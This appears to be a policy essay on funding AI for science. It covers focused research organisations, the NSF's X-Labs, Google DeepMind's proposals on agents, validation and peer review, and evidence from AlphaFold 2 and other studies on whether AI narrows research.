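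They estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps that suit an FRO. At their prices, filling them all would cost $2 billion to $10 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. They are candid about their mistakes, but they don't compare their results with what universities would have achieved with the same money, so nobody can yet say whether FROs are better value than ordinary grants.

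Governments have started to try the model anyway. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, worked with Convergent on the first two British FROs, Meridial and Echo Labs, which launched in April 2026 after ten in the United States (ARIA, 2026). In May, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $1.5 billion over ten years to "X-Labs", independent teams that it will pay as they reach milestones. The NSF first named scientific instruments and quantum systems as topics and has since added three more, including "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems", according to its page on the programme.

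The idea of X-Labs came more from Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, than from Griffin and colleagues. According to the American Institute of Physics, Watney had proposed 25 laboratories for AI in science, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. That would cost at least $1.75 billion. The government is spending less than that and spreading it over subjects beyond AI. It also wants the teams to produce technology that private investors will take up, which may exclude the unprofitable public tools that FROs exist to build.

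It is too early to judge the results, since the first teams were due to begin a nine-month planning phase in December 2026, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. The larger worry is funding for the rest of American science. Buntz (2026), in *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'*, pointed out that the White House had proposed cutting the NSF's core budget by 55%. New institutions depend on universities for trained staff and for users of their tools, so they are a poor substitute for ordinary research funding.

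### What AI agents changed

Griffin and colleagues' 2024 view of AI assistants was reasonable at the time but soon became outdated. They thought that the assistants made "a relatively small contribution to a relatively narrow range of tasks", such as literature reviews. AI still struggled with the deeper creativity and reasoning that scientists use to form hypotheses, and they expected it to need further breakthroughs. In February 2026 mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six in a week. By late 2026 AI systems had proved major mathematical theorems.

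Some of the essay's other premises have held up better. It predicted that slow or complicated laboratory work would be harder for AI to speed up, and this is now the central problem in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*. That July 2026 essay is based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. Mateos-Garcia is not listed as an author, but the acknowledgements name him among the experts who contributed ideas and comments.

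An AI agent is a system, built around a language model, that receives a goal and tools, then plans and carries out the steps itself. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, for example, uses many smaller agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In 2024 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. Within two days it produced five explanations, the first of which matched an unpublished result that his team had spent most of a decade working out. Gary Peltz at Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Two of the three drugs it suggested helped in tests on human liver cells, while neither of the two that Peltz chose did.

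Google DeepMind chose these cases to show its own product, so they don't reveal how often Co-Scientist is wrong. They do show why validation, meaning checking by experiment or proof, matters more as ideas become cheap. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year:

| Situation | Share of tested ideas that are right | Discoveries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists supply 20 ideas | 1 in 10 | 2 |
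| An agent supplies 2,000 ideas of the same quality | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| The agent also picks the best 20 | 1 in 4 | 5 |
| The laboratory doubles its capacity as well | 1 in 4 | 10 |

More ideas help a laboratory only if the agent is good at choosing among them or the laboratory can run more tests. Mathematics is different because a computer can check a proof written in Lean, but people still have to read and understand the results. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than mathematicians can review them.

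Google DeepMind sets four priorities for governments and funders. The first is to give all scientists access to the best agents, much as governments once had to provide supercomputers. Scientists would choose their own tools without lengthy approvals, and their independent tests would show how far the tools can be trusted. Paying for this access is harder, because laboratories will probably spend more overall as agents take on longer tasks, even though the price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. Funders may therefore need bigger budgets or new programmes.

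Junior scientists may reasonably fear that their institutions will pay for AI instead of staff. Google DeepMind acknowledges this and insists that agents are no reason to spend less on science, but a laboratory with a fixed budget still has to choose between staff and AI. The company sells AI, so it gains from this advice. A funder could protect junior posts by giving AI a separate budget and making suppliers compete for it. ARIA has taken a step towards wider access by planning a £100 million call to provide British science with AI systems that can run the whole research process and the facilities to support them (ARIA (2026)).

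Young scientists could also lose skills, or never acquire them, if agents do their work before they have learned to judge it. Google DeepMind proposes including periods of agent-free work in graduate training, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. This usefully corrects the 2024 training proposal, which was almost entirely about using AI more. Nobody has yet established how much unaided practice is enough.

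The second priority is data that agents can use. This means well-documented interfaces for retrieving public data, and secure systems where agents can analyse sensitive records and their actions are logged. The suggested model is OpenSAFELY, which gives human researchers secure access to health data. Google DeepMind also wonders how soon agents could do data stocktakes like the one on fusion.

The third priority is more capacity for validation. This is the main addition to the 2024 essay, which made four proposals but did not call for more laboratories. Public research bodies could rent out bench space and equipment to scientists who want to test predictions. Governments could also build automated laboratories and share them, as the US Department of Energy does with its large facilities. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network, and a robotic chemist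 in Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst, according to the UK strategy. But such laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and automation does not make cells grow faster.

### Peer review

The fourth priority is peer review, in which experts assess papers and grant applications. Scientists now use AI to write more of both, and reviewers can no longer judge much about the quality of an idea from good prose. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Other funders could give more weight to an applicant's record, but this would favour established scientists. Google DeepMind suggests that authors document the prompts and outputs behind their main insights, and that reviewers use AI agents too, starting with fairly objective tasks such as finding errors.

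Many funders and journals forbid reviewers to use AI, though some reviewers use it secretly. Caution is reasonable because a reviewer who pastes an unpublished application into a commercial chatbot may be giving a rival's idea to an outside company. In 2024, Griffin and colleagues raised concerns about confidentiality and doubts about whether AI can recognise truly new work. *Conjecture Machines* offers no specific solution to the confidentiality problem. The obvious one is for funders to run an approved system on secure computers, under a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping the applications or training on them.

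Experiments are needed to find out whether AI can recognise original work. The UK Metascience Unit plans to test AI in grant and journal review. It could have AI score applications alongside human reviewers, without letting the AI's scores affect decisions, and later compare both sets of scores with what the projects achieved. That would take years for the most original research, but errors in statistics or citations would show up immediately, so funders could start by testing AI on those.

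## Would these policies improve science or narrow it?

At Nesta, Mateos-Garcia warned that large companies and deep learning could narrow research. That warning is the most serious objection to the 2024 essay, which urges scientists to use more deep learning, much of it built by large companies.

### What changed between Nesta and Google DeepMind

Google and DeepMind were among the five companies with the most AI preprints in the Nesta data. In the 2022 version of the study, Klinger and colleagues discussed Google's opposition to a paper on the risks of large language models, which they said ended in the dismissal of two of Google's leading ethics researchers. They took this as a sign that companies have strong incentives to play down deep learning's weaknesses, which makes other researchers less likely to look for alternatives.

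His advice changed less than this history might suggest, but the reasons for it did:

| Subject | At Nesta | In the 2024 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Company influence | A risk to the direction of AI research | Companies as partners of public science |
| Methods | Fund alternatives to deep learning | Spread deep learning, and keep supporting some research without AI |
| Public capacity | Give academics enough compute to work without companies | Forecast what scientists need, and pay for engineers and training |
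| Open data | Help fields and techniques that the market neglects | Supply the data that current AI lacks |
| Evidence | Track who steers AI and which ideas lose out | Track who uses AI well, what stops others, and whether it helps or harms science |

Griffin and colleagues repeat the earlier requests for public capacity, data and evidence. But they also expect partnerships between companies and public scientists to become more important, and suggest more funding for the university staff who arrange them. They are open about writing from a private laboratory, which helps readers judge the advice, but none of their proposals would limit a company's influence over what the public scientists study.

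The change can reasonably be defended, because the two texts are mostly about different things. The Nesta study was about AI research narrowing as computer scientists abandon other ways of building AI. The essay raises the possibility that AI could narrow other sciences, if biologists or physicists abandon questions it can't help with. Either can happen without the other. For example, biologists could all use the same kind of model and still study a wider range of proteins than before.

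Deep learning has also achieved a great deal since 2020, so guarding against its failure looks less urgent. Doing so still has some value, because if laboratories in every field come to rely on one family of models, a flaw in that family will affect all of them at once. The essay doesn't explain why this earlier concern should no longer matter to governments.

### Does AI narrow the rest of science?

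Griffin and colleagues take seriously the risk that AI could narrow science. Language models might give thousands of scientists similar suggestions, and scientists might crowd into the problems that suit AI best. Models also learn to smooth over anomalies that a good scientist might follow up. Griffin and colleagues reply partly that science already has these faults, since the pressure to publish rewards safe topics. They add that AI can be creative too, as when AlphaGo played a move that stunned human experts.

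The recommendations' main safeguard against narrowing science is continued support for exploratory research and research without AI. This is good advice, but it takes up only one sentence. None of the four policy proposals sets aside money for such research, and the call for Hilbert problems favors problems chosen in advance over exploration.

The largest study of the question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified about 311,000 among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't.

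To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how wide an area different batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than batches of other papers. Scientists who built on AI papers also engaged with one another's work 22% less.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers, which were only 0.75% of the total, with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. The result would look the same if AI users clustered around topics with plenty of data while everyone else carried on as before. In the paper's 2024 preprint, Hao and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

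The career figures are less settled than their decimal places suggest. In an earlier version, AI users published only 67% more papers. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan quoted that version in *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators.

Other large studies have found mixed results. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields from 1960 to 2024, reports that AI-based research is more concentrated in a few topics than other research, and is cited and retracted more often. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which uses 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, reports that language models at first widened the range of medical research and later narrowed it. It also reports that the share of papers with only statistically significant results rose sharply after the release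 of ChatGPT. This is a loss, because negative results save other scientists from repeating failed work.

By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI were both more novel and more cited, although much depended on how researchers used it. The results are compatible because each paper can contain something new while the papers as a group concentrate in the same area.

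Most of this evidence also concerns older tools. The methods that appear most often in Hao and colleagues' data include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which long predate language models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a theory by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI of limited or moderate ability makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel questions only when AI becomes capable enough. If Gans is right, the narrowing of the past decade is a poor guide to how the AI agents of 2026 will affect science. But a research funder can't tell from the theory how capable AI has to be for that shift to happen.

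### What AlphaFold 2 changed

AlphaFold 2 offers a sharper test because Google DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins almost all at once, in July 2021, so researchers can compare what scientists did before and after. Three studies have done this, and their findings seem at first to contradict one another.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Impacts of AI in Science* by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. It drew on 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. Google DeepMind supported the work, but the lab kept full control of the method, analysis and report.

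*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compares how output changed among scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 and similar structural biologists who didn't. It matches the two groups on publication history, discipline, location and work on COVID-19. AlphaFold 2 users submitted 45% to 49% more structures to the Protein Data Bank, and their structures were less like those already known. The gain in publications was much smaller, at 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that the users may already have been more innovative or better funded.

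*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), found that the rate of determining structures by experiment had hardly changed across the field. Structural biologists used the predictions to help with experiments, not to replace them. An X-ray experiment produces a pattern that is hard to interpret without a rough model of the protein, and AlphaFold 2 can supply one. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports that the use of such starting models rose by 21 percentage points for proteins with no relative whose structure had been solved.

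Hill and Stein found a larger change among biologists who use protein structures in their research. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold 2 rose by 15% to 40%, compared with proteins that already had one. Early drug development has not yet shown a similar increase, perhaps because biologists must first establish that a protein matters in a disease.

In the NBER conference paper *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) asked which proteins the experimenters chose. They calculated how much of each of 530,495 protein structures AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence, then compared how research on well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins changed after the release. For proteins whose entire structure is predicted with high confidence, new experimental structures rose by 41%, and follow-up work on those already solved rose by 64%.

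Laboratories did not produce more structures of previously unsolved proteins, and those they did produce tended to be of close relatives of solved ones. They produced more structures that show a protein changing shape or binding to another molecule, which AlphaFold 2 could not supply, and fewer with a new kind of fold.

The 41% rise is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total. Suppose laboratories solve 100 well-predicted and 100 poorly predicted proteins each year. If the numbers change to 117 and 83, the total is still 200, but the first group has gained 41% relative to the second. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 users can pull ahead of other scientists without the total increasing.

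The findings on novelty are harder to reconcile. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that AlphaFold 2 users solved more unusual proteins, while Mohnen and Gans found that the tool drew experiments towards familiar ones. Perhaps the most adventurous laboratories adopted AlphaFold 2 first, in which case its users would have solved more unusual proteins even if the tool had no effect. Mohnen and Gans largely avoid this problem because they compare proteins rather than users. The proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well also differ from the rest in other ways, but Mohnen and Gans adjusted for many of these differences.

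AlphaFold 2 most likely broadened biology but narrowed the experiments that determine structures. The narrowing matters for data policy because these experiments supply the training data for future models. A laboratory that solves the structure of a protein with no known relatives bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to whoever builds the next model. Public funders could correct this by paying more for such structures, which the essay's data observatories could identify. Mohnen and Gans thank Mateos-Garcia for his insights, which suggests he is willing to help with research that complicates his employer's success story.

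### More papers or more progress?

Griffin and colleagues observe that scientific progress has become more expensive. The American scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century, but the benefits to society have not kept pace. They conclude that scientists need better tools. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, make much the same observation but reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

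Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish production (papers) from progress (better understanding). The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but a scientist can read only so many. In a crowded field, readers fall back on the papers that everyone already cites and overlook unusual ideas. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which discourages slow and risky work. If these are the reasons progress has slowed, AI that makes papers easier to write will slow it further. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

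Two of their other arguments don't depend on this diagnosis. The first is about errors in the use of machine learning. They collected more than 600 papers in 30 fields with mistakes such as testing a model on data it had already seen. Other scientists often can't check for these mistakes because the code and data are missing. Researchers had promised to share them in 1,800 biomedical papers, but in 93% of cases they did not. The second argument is that accurate predictions can keep a wrong theory in use. Astronomers once predicted the planets' movements accurately with the Earth at the centre, by adding more and more small circles to the orbits.

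On reliability, Griffin and colleagues point out in their 2024 essay that science already suffers from statistical mistakes, fraud and unpublished negative results. They suggest that AI could help find faulty images or misleading claims, and that checklists could improve how scientists use AI. These measures are sensible but mostly voluntary. A funder could go further by withholding the last part of a grant until the code and data are public.

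Griffin and colleagues' best example of AI aiding understanding is a group that searched AlphaFold's predicted structures and found an ancient member of the Cas13 family of proteins, which scientists use to edit RNA. The discovery challenged earlier assumptions about how the family evolved, so an opaque model led to a better explanation. They also recall that critics once dismissed the Monte Carlo method, which solves problems by random sampling, as mere computation. These cases show that prediction can lead to understanding, but not how often it does.

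Kapoor and Narayanan's case also has weaknesses. Nobody has a good measure of progress, and AlphaFold does not score as disruptive on one prominent index of how much a paper disrupts its field. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Kapoor and Narayanan were judging the language models of July 2025, not the far more capable AI that technology leaders had in mind. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support this objection because they settled questions that had been open for decades, which is progress by any reasonable standard. The warning about errors still applies in laboratory and social science, where a computer can't check the result.

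The two sides disagree less about policy than their essays' titles suggest. Both want more metascience and better training in avoiding errors. But Kapoor and Narayanan told the senators that scientists already have strong career reasons to use AI, so governments should stop encouraging adoption and pay for quality control instead. They would also fund research in areas where current AI doesn't work. The essay mentions non-AI research in only one sentence, so any government that adopts the Hilbert call should fund this work too.

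The essay shows how easily weak evidence spreads. When Griffin and colleagues removed the discredited materials-science study from it in May 2025, they recommended metascience writer Stuart Buck's account of the warning signs and called the episode a reminder to be sceptical of big claims.

They deserve credit for correcting the error in public. But if five authors whose essay calls for better evidence relied on the study, governments will probably make similar mistakes unless they wait for independent confirmation before basing policy on a striking result. The AlphaFold studies are a safer basis for policy because the Protein Data Bank is public, so economists who disagree can examine the same records.

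### Google's own interest

Three months after the essay, Google published *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI* (2025), which builds on it. This is a company document, so its requests are not Mateos-Garcia's. It has three parts, the "three I's". Infrastructure means national centres, and an international one, that give scientists data, models and compute. Investment means long-term public funding, training and prize competitions. Both follow the essay fairly closely. The third part, innovation, is about the law, and most of it is new:

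- *Copyright.* Governments should let developers train AI on publicly available material, either as fair use or under an exception for text and data mining.
- *Privacy.* The law should weigh data protection against the benefits of AI, and deal with harmful outputs more than with the data used in development.
- *Data flows.* Countries should not force organisations to keep data within their borders.
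- *Regulation.* Rules should depend on how people use AI and how risky that use is, not on the underlying technology.

Scientists would benefit from some of these policies. A researcher who wants to analyse a million papers needs to know whether it is legal, and a medical model trained on data from patients in many countries is likely to work for more people. But the same rules would cover commercial chatbots, where Google has far more money at stake. Because science is a popular cause, invoking it makes a broad exemption for AI companies easier to defend.

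One request does address the old Nesta worry about lock-in. Google wants cloud companies to make it easy to move data and software between providers, so that researchers don't depend on a single one. Researchers would still need a cloud provider, though, unless the proposed national centres had enough computing power of their own.

Governments can adopt some of these policies without the others. European copyright law already separates data mining for research from commercial mining, and lets copyright owners opt out of the latter. A government could open its scientific data, build the national centres and give researchers a clear right to mine published papers, then decide separately what AI companies should pay for the material they use.
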